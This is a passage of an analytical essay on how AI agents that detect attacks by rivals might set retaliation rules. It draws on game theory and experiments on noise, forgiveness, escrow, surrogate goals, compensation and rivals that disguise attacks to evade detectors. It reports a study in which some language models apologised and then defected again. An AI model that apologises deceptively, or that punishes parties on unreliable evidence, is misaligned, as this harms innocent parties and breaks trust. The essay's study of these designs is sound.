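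The agent can usually see what its owner lost in an attack but not what the attacker gained, which makes it hard to set a penalty that deters without being excessive. A firm that copies a rival's customer list might gain 80 while the rival loses 10, and a penalty scaled to the loss would be about 11, too little to deter the firm. A vandal might gain 5 and do 500 in damage, and a penalty on the same scale would be far larger than deterrence requires. Scaling the penalty to the harm works best for thefts of money, where one side gains roughly what the other loses.

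### Leaving retaliation to chance

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* has a chapter on "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener doesn't fully control whether the punishment follows. An agent can make such a threat by announcing the probability that it will retaliate after an alarm. As shown earlier, retaliating half the time has the same effect on the margin as halving the penalty.

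Retaliating after only a random share of alarms is most useful when only one penalty is available, such as expelling a firm from a network. In the illustration, an agent that retaliates after about 23% of alarms just deters a gain of 20. It misfires about 4.5 times, and each misfire does 100 in damage, so the total is again 455.

Although the two penalties do the same direct harm, they may lead to different amounts of harm from counterstrikes. Suppose, as before, that half of all misfires provoke a counterstrike that does 100 units of harm to the agent's side. The mild penalty misfires 20 times and leads to 1,000 units of counterstrike harm, while the random severe penalty leads to only about 230. But if victims hit back only when badly hurt, the mild penalty is safer.

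Baliga and colleagues point out that the retaliation probabilities in their model can also represent how hard the defender retaliates. In their example of North Korea's code snippet, the defender could impose the full penalty whenever it finds the snippet and a third of the penalty after every plain alarm, instead of imposing the full penalty after a third of plain alarms.

A random response is harder to verify because, when an attack goes unpunished, onlookers can't tell whether the random draw ruled out retaliation or the agent was never committed to retaliating. The designer can reduce this doubt by tying the draw to a random number that anyone can look up and nobody controls, such as the result of a public lottery.

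### How one mistake becomes a feud

The discussion so far has treated each alarm as a separate event. When agents deal with each other repeatedly, one agent's punishment may also set off the other's trigger. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect.

The best-known strategy for this game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving code of all 63 entries to the second tournament working again and reran the contest 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. The runner-up, with 31%, was a more elaborate version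 by Otto Borufsen that could break out of mutual or alternating defections.

Those games had no noise: every move was carried out and seen as intended. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, notes that tit for tat is weak when players can misread a move. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and A wrongly thinks that B defected. A defects in the next round, B copies that in the round after, and A then copies B. They keep taking turns punishing each other until another mistake, which may either restore cooperation or leave both defecting in every round.

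If mistakes keep happening at any steady rate, however low, each player cooperates only half the time in the long run. Under the tournament's scoring, each player's average falls from the 3 points a round earned by mutual cooperation to 2.25.

One remedy is generosity, which means letting some defections pass at random. The table shows generosity applied to two committed agents like the one in the illustration. Each registers 90% of the other's strikes as attacks and strikes back unless it forgives.

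| Alarms each side forgives | Margin | Misfires by one agent over 1,000 quiet periods | Strikes by both sides that follow, misfires included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 20 | 200 |
| 10% | 79 | 18 | 95 |
| 25% | 66 | 15 | 46 |
| 50% | 44 | 10 | 18 |

Forgiving one alarm in ten lowers the margin by a tenth but more than halves the number of strikes, because each strike in a feud gives the other side another chance to forgive and end it. A rival that never hits back benefits much less, since it would suffer 18 misfires instead of 20.

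Another remedy is contrition, in which a player that defected by mistake accepts the other's punishment without retaliating, so the feud ends after one exchange. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared these remedies using tournaments, simulations and theory. They also considered Pavlov, a strategy that switches its move after a low payoff. They found that generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit for tat was even better at quickly restoring cooperation with players that had.

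Their noise consisted of errors in carrying out a choice, which the player who made them can notice. But an agent that retaliates on a false alarm believes it was attacked, so it sees no reason to be contrite and will treat the victim's reply as a second attack. Contrition can help such an agent only if something, such as a review after every retaliation, reveals the mistake before the reply arrives, whereas generosity doesn't depend on discovering the mistake.

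### Punishment that ends

A designer can also limit a feud by fixing the length of the punishment in advance. The classic model is Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Firms in a cartel agree to restrict output, but none can see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats or if demand is weak. When the price drops below a set level, all the firms compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement.

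If the punishment is long enough, no firm gains by cheating, so every price war in the model begins with weak demand. The firms know this, but they still carry out each price war because cheating would become profitable if they didn't.

A variation on the illustration shows why the length of a suspension matters. Suppose the agent can punish its rival only by suspending a business relationship worth 10 per period to the rival. A three-period suspension gives a margin of about 25, which deters a gain of 20, but a two-period suspension gives only about 17, which does not.

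With a false-alarm rate of 2% per period, the relationship runs for 50 periods on average before a false alarm. If each suspension lasts three periods, the two sides do business about 94% of the time. If the agent instead ended the relationship permanently, its first mistake would eliminate all the remaining value. A permanent cut-off would deter more, but much of the extra deterrence would be unnecessary against a rival that gains 20.

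Suspension penalizes a rival only as much as the rival values the relationship. A rival that was about to leave anyway loses nothing, so no length of suspension will deter it.

### How people respond to noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers at Harvard. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main version, the computer changed each intended move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been changed, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the version.

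When the benefit was 3, no pair of strategies could sustain cooperation in equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. With larger benefits, they cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. The table shows how behaviour in the last four games of each session varied with the error rate when the benefit was 8.

| | No errors | One move in 16 | One move in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
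| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People were more forgiving of defections that could have been accidents, and many said so in a questionnaire. With errors in one move out of 16, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 42% of players waited for three defections in a row before punishing, 24% waited for two, and only 4% played tit for tat. Nobody seemed to use Pavlov, although theorists had predicted it for the version of the game with the largest benefit.

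Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever an equilibrium with cooperation existed, and the successful strategies did not retaliate against a first defection. When the benefit of cooperation was at least twice its cost, tit for tat did so badly against itself under noise that a player facing it would have earned more by always cooperating. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the study, and it succeeded.

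The players' patience would be a poor model for an agent that guards against one large theft, because in the experiment the partner lost a few points from a single defection and the game would probably continue. An agent that waits for alarms in two consecutive periods almost never misfires, but in the illustration its margin against a single attack is only about 3.5. In repeated play, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating also does well against anyone who waits for two defections in a row, which is why the waiting strategy was not an equilibrium in any version.

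### Penalties that destroy less

Deterrence depends on what the rival loses, so a penalty can deter without destroying anything. If two firms each place 100 in escrow, an agent can punish an attack by claiming the other side's deposit. The penalty is still 100 and the margin is still 88. An innocent rival still loses 2,000 through misfires, but the agent's side receives that money, so the two sides together lose only the cost of running the scheme.

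A transfer also makes the threat easier to believe. The earlier credibility calculation assumed that an unbound agent would never retaliate, because retaliation hurts the retaliator. But collecting a deposit is profitable, so a rival would expect even an unbound agent to do it.

The same profit gives the agent's owner a reason to want false alarms. At a penalty of 100, raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10% would bring in another 8,000 over 1,000 quiet periods, while the margin would fall only from 88 to 80. Sending the deposit to a charity or a common fund removes this incentive, but the owner then no longer profits from collecting, so the extra credibility is lost too. Either way, the rival must agree to post a deposit, and a determined attacker will refuse.

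Surrogate goals go further by trying to make the penalty harmless to everyone. In this proposal from research on conflict between AI systems, a designer gives an agent an added goal that matters to nobody else, such as a strong aversion to some worthless pattern of data being stored on a certain server. The agent treats that outcome as equally bad as a real loss. Others can then threaten to store the pattern instead of threatening something valuable, and if they carry out the threat by mistake, no person is worse off.

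In the illustration, suppose the rival's agent has such a goal and counts the stored pattern as a loss of 100. The same margin of 88 applies to its decisions, and 20 misfires do no real damage. But the designer of the retaliating agent can't arrange this alone, because the rival's agent is the one that needs the surrogate goal. The rival's owner also loses nothing when the pattern is stored, so an owner who wanted an attack could order it or replace the agent with one that lacks the goal. A surrogate goal deters only while the rival's agent makes its own decisions and its owner can't easily change the agent. The retaliating side would need to verify both conditions before giving up a penalty that does real damage.

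### Repaying the innocent

Compensation after a proven misfire improves deterrence as well as fairness. If the agent's side finds every error and repays it in full, staying quiet costs nothing and the margin rises from 88 to 90. If it finds and repays a share r of its misfires, the margin is

[d − f × (1 − r)] × P

so repaying half of them gives a margin of 89.

Repaying the innocent adds little deterrence, and wrongly repaying attackers can easily cancel that gain. Suppose guilty parties pass as innocent and are repaid for a share w of their punishments. The expected penalty for attacking then falls to d × (1 − w) × P. Even if every innocent rival is repaid, the margin drops below the original 88 once w exceeds about 2.2%, or one punished attacker in 45. The main benefit of repayment is that the innocent recover their 2,000.

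The agent's side pays this compensation, so a designer who previously had little reason to care about misfires now saves money by building a better detector. Compensation should not exceed the penalty, or a rival could profit by provoking false alarms. Some harm, such as lost customers or a counterstrike already under way, is hard to repay.

A promise to compensate has the same weakness as a threat to retaliate. Once a misfire has happened, the agent's side would rather keep the money. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when compensation is voluntary. The experimenters paired Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 each with a copy of itself, and told both copies how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, and an apology could include taking on some of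 the other's penalty points. Then both chose their next moves.

The most relevant cases are the 30 trials per model in which one agent had defected against a cooperator. The defector had a penalty of 0 and its victim had a penalty of 10. Every defector apologised, but not all paid.

| Model | Paid compensation | Average payment, out of 10 | Both cooperated next, after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
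| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 3% |

On average, no model repaid more than half of the victim's loss. Gemini's victims responded better when it paid. When it apologised without paying, it cooperated in all 22 cases, but its victim defected in 18. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with mutual cooperation following 9 of its 16 unpaid apologies but only 3 of its 14 paid ones. Mistral always paid but defected again in 40% of trials. Ufeoshi and colleagues warn that these are associations, since the models chose when to pay.

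Apologies alone were an even poorer guide to behaviour. In a separate experiment without payments, one copy of Mistral had exploited another. In all 30 trials where the two had no record of earlier rounds, both apologised and then both defected.

The agents in these games knew who had defected, whereas an agent that misfires must first discover its error. The results are still a good reason not to leave compensation to the model's judgment. If a rule fixed the amount and the proof required, and the money were already in escrow, an innocent rival could count on being compensated.

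### When a milder weapon weakens the threat

The main objection to milder responses comes from the part of Baliga and colleagues' model that covers different kinds of retaliation. Each weapon has three properties: the damage it does to the target, the benefit the defender gets from using it, and the loss the defender suffers from using it on an innocent party. After an alarm, the defender picks the weapon with the best expected result, or does nothing.

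According to their Proposition 5, giving the defender a weapon at least as destructive as the old one never leads to more attacks, because after any given alarm the defender either responds as before or switches to something worse for the target. Adding a weaker weapon may lead to more attacks, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may use it when it would otherwise have used the strong one, and potential attackers can foresee this.

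Giving a defender a weaker weapon can raise or lower the damage it does, as an invented variation on the illustration shows. An uncommitted defender has a strong weapon that does 100 in damage. The defender gains 50 by using it on a guilty target and loses 50 by using it on an innocent one, so it uses the weapon only when at least 50% sure of guilt. It then gets a weak weapon that does 30 in damage, with a gain of 40 against a guilty target and a loss of 10 against an innocent one. The defender now uses the weak weapon when it is between 20% and 80% sure, and the strong one only above 80%. The damage therefore rises from 0 to 30 when the defender is between 20% and 50% sure, and falls from 100 to 30 when it is between 50% and 80% sure.

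| Rival's gain | Periods with an attack, strong weapon only | Periods with an attack, both weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 60 | 2.2% | 8.2% |

The weak weapon deters a rival who would gain 20 from an attack, and the defender will use it on little evidence, so attacks become rarer. A rival who would gain 60 is not deterred and keeps attacking until attacks are so common that an alarm leaves the defender 80% sure. In both rows, misfires do the same harm with or without the weak weapon, so only the number of attacks changes.

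Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender can benefit from committing never to use a less destructive weapon. They relate this result to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for nuclear retaliation against devastating non-nuclear attacks. They say their model gives some support to the spirit of that policy but leaves out objections such as the danger of making first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

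The objection does not apply to an agent whose steps are fixed in advance. As with finer evidence, the harm comes from a choice made after the alarm, and such an agent makes no choice then. Adding a mild response to its options can't make the best available rule worse, because the designer can leave it out or use it only for alarms that would otherwise bring no response.

A designer can still choose a bad rule, and the temptation can return wherever the rule calls for judgment. In the two-step design, a person or a system must decide whether the attack is confirmed. If rivals think a cautious reviewer will confirm only 40% of true alarms instead of 80%, the margin they see falls from 77 to about 52. If they think the further penalty will never come, it falls to about 26.

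The designer can guard against this by reversing the default, so that the agent automatically imposes the remaining 70 after a fixed delay unless a check clears the suspect. If the check works equally well, the margin and the harm are unchanged. But if it breaks down or nobody carries it out, the agent imposes the full 100 after every alarm, which restores the margin of 88 and the 2,000 in harm to the innocent.

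## Whether a threat that sometimes hits the innocent is worth making

Milder penalties, fixed steps and compensation all still let the agent punish a rival when a detector raises an alarm. A more cautious designer might refuse to give the agent that power. The detector could still warn its owner, block a download or close an account, and a false alarm would then inconvenience an innocent rival instead of imposing a penalty of 100.

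The argument for disarming is strongest where few attacks would happen even without the threat. If an attack in the illustration does 100 in damage and the rival gets one chance to attack in 1,000 periods, the threat prevents 100 in damage over that time, while false alarms do about 2,000 in damage to the innocent.

Wrongful punishment also adds the harm of the punishment itself, which a missed attack does not. *Better that ten guilty* (Rizzolli and Saraceno, 2013) uses this to justify the bias of criminal courts against wrongful convictions. It quotes Richard Posner's view that it probably takes several wrongful acquittals to do as much social harm as one wrongful conviction, because imprisonment is expensive.

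*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) goes further and rejects milder penalties as a compromise. It argues that the punisher either knows enough to impose the best sanction or knows too little to impose any. It notes that the International Court of Justice similarly puts the burden of proof on a state that claims to have acted in self-defence.

The case against letting the detector trigger retaliation is much stronger if false alarms weaken deterrence as well as hurt the innocent, and if punishing on poor evidence leaves everyone worse off than not punishing at all. Economists have tested both claims and disputed the first.

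### Whether false alarms weaken deterrence

In 1986 the economist Ivan Png argued that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as much as letting the guilty go. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) illustrates this with a fine of $50 and a 50% chance of convicting an offender. The expected fine is $25, so anyone who gains more than that offends. If courts also convict 10% of innocent people, an innocent person can expect to pay $5 on average. Offending then adds only $20 to the expected fine, so anyone who gains more than $20 offends. Convicting no innocent people but only 40% of offenders would have the same effect.

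Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that Png's reasoning fails for mistakes about identity, in which someone is convicted of another person's crime. These differ from mistakes about the act, in which someone is punished for something that never happened, such as when a faulty camera leads to a speeding fine. A bank robber can still go to prison for another person's robbery, so the guilty and the innocent face the same risk of mistaken identity. In the example, this risk adds $5 to the expected loss of both, so the threshold stays at $25. For an AI agent, a false alarm is a mistake about the act and a misidentification is a mistake about identity.

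Garoupa and Rizzolli replied that every mistake about identity also lets a real offender go. If this lowers the chance of correctly convicting an offender from 50% to 40%, the threshold drops to $20 again. Their formal model implies a larger drop when some people don't offend. If half the population offends and everyone has a 10% chance of conviction for somebody else's crime, one offender in five goes free because another person is convicted of their crime. That lowers the rate of correct convictions to 30% and the threshold to $15.

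This reply assumes the court would otherwise have caught those offenders. Lando accepted that a wrongful conviction can end an investigation, but thought the effect was usually small. Even if courts convicted the wrong person for 10% of crimes, and would have found the right one in 30% of those cases, correcting every mistake would raise the chance of punishment by only three percentage points.

If the agent in the illustration blames the wrong party for 10% of attacks, its margin depends on how many of those attackers it would otherwise have caught. The margin falls from 88 to 78 if it would have caught all of them, stays at 88 if it would have caught none, and is 85 on Lando's figures. The designer can reduce the loss by having the agent keep looking for the attacker after it retaliates. Lando expected a larger effect when an offender deliberately frames someone, because the offender can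 then count on the mistake.

Misidentification does little harm where attacks are rare. With one attack in 1,000 periods, this agent would blame the wrong party about once in 10,000 periods, but it would misfire about 200 times in that span because of false alarms. Obidzinski and Oytana (2016) point out in *How does the probability of convicting the wrong person affect the standard of evidence* that each crime raises everyone else's risk of punishment for it. Deterring attacks therefore protects bystanders from misidentification, but false alarms continue however well the threat works. Png's result will therefore apply to most of a committed agent's misfires.

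### When a false alarm matters less

Png's result needs some qualification even for false alarms. *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* (2015), which Lando wrote with Murat Mungan, points out that people who obey the law are less likely to face a court. If a court acts only after some harm, and lawful behaviour causes none, then lawful behaviour doesn't lead to a trial and can't be wrongly punished.

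A detector that is always running can misfire in any period, even when there has been no attack. A designer can make it more like a court by running it only after some visible harm, such as data leaving the company. Suppose this harm has an innocent cause in one quiet period in 20, and the detector raises a false alarm in 2% of those cases. Misfires then fall from 20 to 1 over 1,000 quiet periods. If every attack causes the harm and the detector still catches 90% of attacks, the margin rises to 89.9 percentage points.

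False alarms also matter less if they bring a smaller penalty. *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?* (Sarel, 2020) shows that false alarms and missed attacks weaken deterrence equally only if the innocent and the guilty receive the same punishment. In the two-step design described earlier, the agent imposes a penalty of 30 after an alarm and another 70 if the alarm is confirmed. An innocent rival then loses about 31 on average per false alarm, while an attacker loses 86 per detected attack. An extra percentage point of false alarms lowers the margin by about 0.3, compared with about 0.9 for an extra point of missed attacks.

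Rivals may also change their behaviour to avoid false alarms. Lando gives the example of a driver who slows down because the police may overestimate his speed. If measurements are very unreliable, however, slowing down hardly helps, and he might as well drive faster. A firm could similarly stop its coding agents from using the tools that intruders favour. Suppose this costs the firm 1 per period and cuts false alarms from 2% to 0.5%. Over 1,000 quiet periods, the designer sees misfires fall from 20 to 5. The innocent firm saves money overall but still loses 1,500, of which 1,000 comes from avoiding the tools and only 500 from misfires.

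Some innocent parties will stop dealing with the agent altogether. Lando credits Png with noting that the risk of wrongful punishment can act as a tax on an activity. In the illustration the tax is 2 per period, so any partner that gains less than that from dealing with the agent would do better to stop. Counting misfires would not reveal this loss either.

Onlookers' reactions could strengthen or weaken the threat. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports the economist Isaac Ehrlich's suggestion that wrongful convictions may deter if other people believe they are correct. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* gives a reason to expect the opposite when errors are frequent, since people then learn less from a criminal record about the person who has it. Suppose half of the penalty of 100 comes from other firms refusing to deal with a punished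 rival. If those firms learned that only 4% of triggers were real, they might keep dealing with the rival, and the margin would fall from 88 to 44.

### Two experiments on theft

Rizzolli and Stanca tested Png's result with students at the University of Milan–Bicocca. Each participant decided whether to steal €10 from another. A thief who was caught kept the money but paid a €10 fine, so theft brought no profit if the checks were perfect.

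In the first experiment, 48 people made decisions under every set of rules. With perfect checks, 29% stole. When half of thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole, and when half of honest participants had to pay it, 87% did. When a quarter of thieves escaped and a quarter of honest participants were fined, 77% stole. In all three cases with errors, stealing paid €5 more on average than staying honest.

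The second experiment gave each of 144 people a single decision, with 36 under each set of rules. Participants who started with €10 stole more often when the error was a wrongful fine (92%) than when it was a missed theft (75%). Rizzolli and Stanca suspected that the amounts at stake explained this. When honest participants might be fined, honesty left them with either nothing or €10, while stealing guaranteed €10. When thieves might escape, honesty guaranteed €10 and stealing brought either €10 or €20. People who dislike risk usually care more about the difference between nothing and €10 than about the difference between €10 and €20.

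To check this, the experimenters changed the starting money so that each error came with the other's stakes.

| Error | Starting money | Possible final amounts | Stole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of thieves escape | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75% |
| Half of honest people pay | €10 | €0 or €10 | 92% |
| Half of thieves escape | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94% |
| Half of honest people pay | €20 | €10 or €20 | 78% |

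When the stakes were equal, the type of error made no significant difference. Rizzolli and Stanca found no sign of an aversion to wrongful punishment beyond ordinary dislike of risk. A rival program that maximises expected money should therefore treat the two errors alike, as Png assumed. A small firm that a single misfire could bankrupt would be more sensitive to false alarms.

The experiments are less useful for judging how much a designer should worry. Their fine equalled the loot, so even a small error made theft profitable, and the errors were large. In the illustration, the rival with a gain of 20 would attack only if false alarms reached 70%, although a rival with a gain of 87 would attack once they passed 3%. At the illustration's rate of 2%, false alarms weaken the threat slightly, but the main problem is the harm they do to the innocent.

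### Whether groups gain from punishing on poor evidence

Experiments on cooperation measure the benefits and costs of punishment. In Ambrus and Greiner (2012), *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, 339 people played 50 rounds in groups of three. In each round, a player could keep 20 points or contribute them, which gave each of the three members 10 points. In half of the experimental conditions, as in the voting experiment described earlier, contributors had a 10% chance of appearing as non-contributors in the public record.

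Some groups had no way to punish. In others, players could spend 1 point to deduct 3 from another member, up to what that member had earned in the round. In a severe version, each point spent deducted 6, with no such limit.

| | No punishment | Ordinary | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per round, accurate records | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| Earnings per round, 10% errors | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |
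| Average contribution, 10% errors | 4.04 | 9.60 | 16.04 |

When the record contained errors, ordinary punishment more than doubled contributions but lowered earnings. The extra cooperation was worth about 2.8 points per player per round, while punishing and being punished cost 5.7. Severe punishment brought 6.0 points of extra cooperation and cost 4.5, so earnings were roughly the same as with no punishment.

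The evidence that ordinary punishment was worse than none is mixed. The difference in group averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.32), but a regression on individual decisions found a significant loss. Severe punishment did better than ordinary punishment on both tests. The results were stable over the second half of the game, so learning alone does not explain the losses.

Ambrus and Greiner again found that contributors became less likely to contribute after other players punished them, though this effect was somewhat weaker when the contributors' records had been wrong. Punishment made non-contributors more likely to contribute.

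Grechenig and colleagues varied the quality of the evidence more widely. Their 192 participants played ten rounds in groups of four and saw reports of one another's contributions that were accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. An inaccurate report showed a random number. With punishment and fully accurate reports, players earned 36.7 per round. With punishment and 50% accuracy, they earned 31.2, compared with 35.3 in groups with the same accuracy but no punishment. At 90% accuracy, groups did about as well with punishment as without it.

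Players could have avoided the loss by not punishing, but they punished more often as the evidence got worse. They punished on 25% of occasions when reports were 50% accurate, compared with 13% when reports were accurate. Their punishments became slightly milder, but not enough to make up for being more frequent and less well aimed.

The experiment that comes closest to testing a committed agent is Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, because a computer imposed the fines by a fixed rule. The 390 participants, first-year economics students in Copenhagen, played in groups of five. Each player chose how many of 20 points to keep and how many to contribute, and paid a fine of 0.6 or 0.8 for every point kept. In one condition the computer sometimes charged the full fine whatever the player had done, and in the other it sometimes charged nothing. Each error occurred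 with a probability of 25% or 50%.

Errors cut contributions by 23% to 42%. The two kinds of error did about equal damage, as Png's result predicts, except that wrongful fines did more when the fine was 0.8 and the error rate was 50%. In nearly every version, players earned less with error-prone fines than they had in the first round of the experiment, without fines. This comparison is demanding because contributions without fines started at about 40% of the endowment and then declined.

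The students also disliked wrongful fines more than missed ones, and on average would give up about 4 to 5 points to have errors that spared free riders instead of errors that punished contributors. Markussen and colleagues found that the money at stake could explain this preference without an added sense of injustice. When contributions and error rates are equal, both errors weaken the incentive to cooperate by the same amount, but only wrongful fines take money from people who cooperated.

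### Penalties too mild to deter

The main problem in these results was that the punishment did not deter enough, not that it was mild. In Ambrus and Greiner's game, a player earned 10 more points by keeping the points than by contributing them. Under ordinary punishment with errors, players with a record of not contributing lost about 6.7 points, and those with a record of contributing lost about 1.2. After allowing for wrong records, choosing not to contribute raised a player's expected loss by only about 5 points. Under severe punishment, it raised the loss by about 7.6. Both increases were too small to deter a purely selfish player in a single round, although many people cooperated anyway.

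The fines in Copenhagen fell short for the same reason. Players gained 0.7 by keeping a point, so a reliable fine of 0.8 was enough to deter a selfish player. With a 25% error rate, the difference in expected fines between keeping a point and contributing it fell to 0.6, less than the gain from keeping it. A fine of about 0.94 would have restored deterrence. If everyone had then contributed, each player would have earned about 25 points after wrongful fines, compared with about 22 without any fines.

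At a 50% error rate, the fine would have to exceed 1.4. Players who all contributed would then earn only about 16 after wrongful fines, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody contributed. If the errors only let free riders escape, the same fine would leave contributors with the full 30. Harsher fines can therefore make up for missed offences with little loss to contributors, but when contributors are wrongly fined, the fines needed can take away more than cooperation adds.

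The illustration has the same pattern. Suppose the rival gets 10 chances to attack in 1,000 periods, and each attack does 100 units of damage. The totals below leave out harm to attackers.

| Penalty | Does the rival attack? | Damage from attacks | Harm to the innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 20 | Yes | 1,000 | about 400 | about 1,400 |
| 25 | No | 0 | about 500 | about 500 |
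| 100 | No | 0 | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |

A penalty of 20 is worse than none, because the margin of 17.6 doesn't deter the rival and misfires still hurt the innocent. A penalty of 25 halves the total, while a penalty of 100 doubles it. The view that intermediate sanctions are likely to be a mistake is therefore too broad. Grechenig and colleagues varied the quality of the evidence and let players choose how hard to punish, so they did not test a mild penalty large enough to deter.

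A designer who doesn't know how much the rival gains from an attack cannot be sure which row of the table applies. If the gain is 30 instead of 20, a penalty of 25 also fails, and disarming the agent would have been better. Setting the penalty higher than seems necessary protects against this mistake, but it also makes each misfire more harmful, so the threat has to prevent more attacks to be worth making. With a penalty of 100, the rival would otherwise have to attack more than about 20 times in 1,000 periods, compared with about 5 times for a penalty of 25 that deters it.

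Requiring better evidence can do more to make a threat worth making than reducing the penalty can. If two of three independent detectors must agree, a penalty of 100 does only about 120 in harm over 1,000 quiet periods, so the threat would be worth making if it prevented two attacks.

### How committed agents differ from groups of people

People in the experiments by Ambrus and Greiner and by Grechenig and colleagues decided for themselves when to punish. Some punished members whose records showed that they had contributed. A committed agent would do that only if its rule required it. But discretion cannot fully explain the losses, because the computer in Copenhagen had none and players usually still earned less than they had at first, when there were no fines.

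The groups also had to find out how severely others would punish, while a committed agent can announce its rule in advance. If rivals believe the announcement, it can deter them before anyone is punished. In this respect, the experiments probably understate what a committed agent could achieve.

But accusations in the experiments were much more reliable than the triggers in the illustration, because free riding was common and most records of it were true. At the average contribution rates in Ambrus and Greiner's game, about 8% of the records of not contributing were wrong under ordinary punishment, and about 29% under severe punishment. In the illustration, with one attack in 1,000 periods, 96% of triggers are false. If punishment can fail to produce a net benefit when most accusations are true, a designer has even more reason to check whether it will produce one when nearly all of them are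 false.

People's reactions to unfair punishment may not carry over to programs either. A contributor who stops contributing after a wrongful penalty may be angry, or may have concluded that honesty brings no benefit. A rival program that only compares expected losses doesn't get angry, and one misfire will change its behaviour only if it revises its estimates of the detection and false-alarm rates. The program's owner may still react like the people in the experiments, and make the program hostile or end the relationship.

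The no-punishment groups also benefited from the fact that many people cooperate without any threat, and an unarmed agent may not have that advantage. Some firms would leave a competitor's data alone out of honesty or fear of the law, while others would steal it at every opportunity. The value of arming the detector depends on how many attacks would happen without the threat, which an armed agent cannot observe directly because deterred attacks leave no trace. The trial without penalties suggested earlier would also measure how often attacks occur, but the owner would bear the damage from any attacks during it.

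## Whether rivals can exploit a cautious agent

A designer can measure a detector's error rates on past attacks, but those rates may not apply to attacks planned by a rival that knows how the agent works. Such a rival can keep an attack so small or ambiguous that the detector abstains, make the attack look like somebody else's, or take what it wants before a delayed response arrives. It can even attack to make the agent punish a third party.

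### Attacks that stay ambiguous

In the illustration, the agent that abstains on doubtful alarms has a margin of about 75, because 75% of attacks set off a confident alarm. Suppose a rival learns to disguise its attacks so that only 15% set off a confident alarm and the other 85% set off a doubtful one. The margin falls to (0.15 − 0.002) × 100, or about 15, so a rival that stands to gain 20 would attack. A trial in quiet periods would not reveal the problem, because the agent would still misfire only twice in 1,000.

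The agent can counter this by retaliating after a random 20% of doubtful alarms. It then punishes 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 32% of disguised attacks and misfires in 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.018 = 0.56% of quiet periods. The margin recovers to about 31, and the agent misfires 5.6 times over 1,000 quiet periods instead of the original 20.

| Response to doubtful alarms | Margin, ordinary attacks | Margin, disguised attacks | Harm over 1,000 quiet periods |
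|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 15 | 200 |
| Penalty of 100, one time in five | 77 | 31 | 560 |
| Penalty of 20, every time | 77 | 31 | 560 |
| Penalty of 100, every time | 88 | 98 | 2,000 |
| None, but confident alarms bring 136 | 102 | 20 | 272 |

The policy in the last row does less harm than answering doubtful alarms, but it deters the rival only narrowly, and only because the disguise fails 15% of the time. If the disguise failed 5% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 417, and if it never failed, no penalty would be enough. An agent that answers one doubtful alarm in four deters even a rival with a perfect disguise, by a margin of 24, but does 650 in harm. A designer who doesn't know how good the rival's disguise is should therefore have the agent answer at least some alarms of every kind.

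The small penalty imposed every time does as well as the random one, and it immediately shows a rival that the agent noticed.

Disguise may also reduce the rival's gain. If the rival can stay ambiguous only by taking 14 instead of 20, the margin of 15 still deters it.

### Adding up weak signals

A rival that can't take 20 units at once without being noticed may take 5 at a time. Suppose each small attack sets off a doubtful alarm 30% of the time and never a confident one. An agent that retaliates only on confident alarms will never punish this rival, however often it attacks.

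A sequential test combines evidence over time. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War. In the variant here, the agent keeps a score for each rival, starting at 1. After each period it multiplies the score by how many times likelier that period's evidence would be if the rival were making small attacks than if it were not. A doubtful alarm multiplies the score by 0.30 ÷ 0.018, or about 17, and a period without an alarm multiplies it by 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.71. The agent retaliates when the score passes 1,000, then resets it to 1. The score never falls below 1, so a rival cannot earn credit through a long spell of good behaviour.

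Three doubtful alarms within seven periods trigger retaliation. A rival that attacks in every period lasts about 12 periods on average, gaining about 60 before losing 100. An innocent rival suffers only about 0.1 extra misfires over 1,000 quiet periods.

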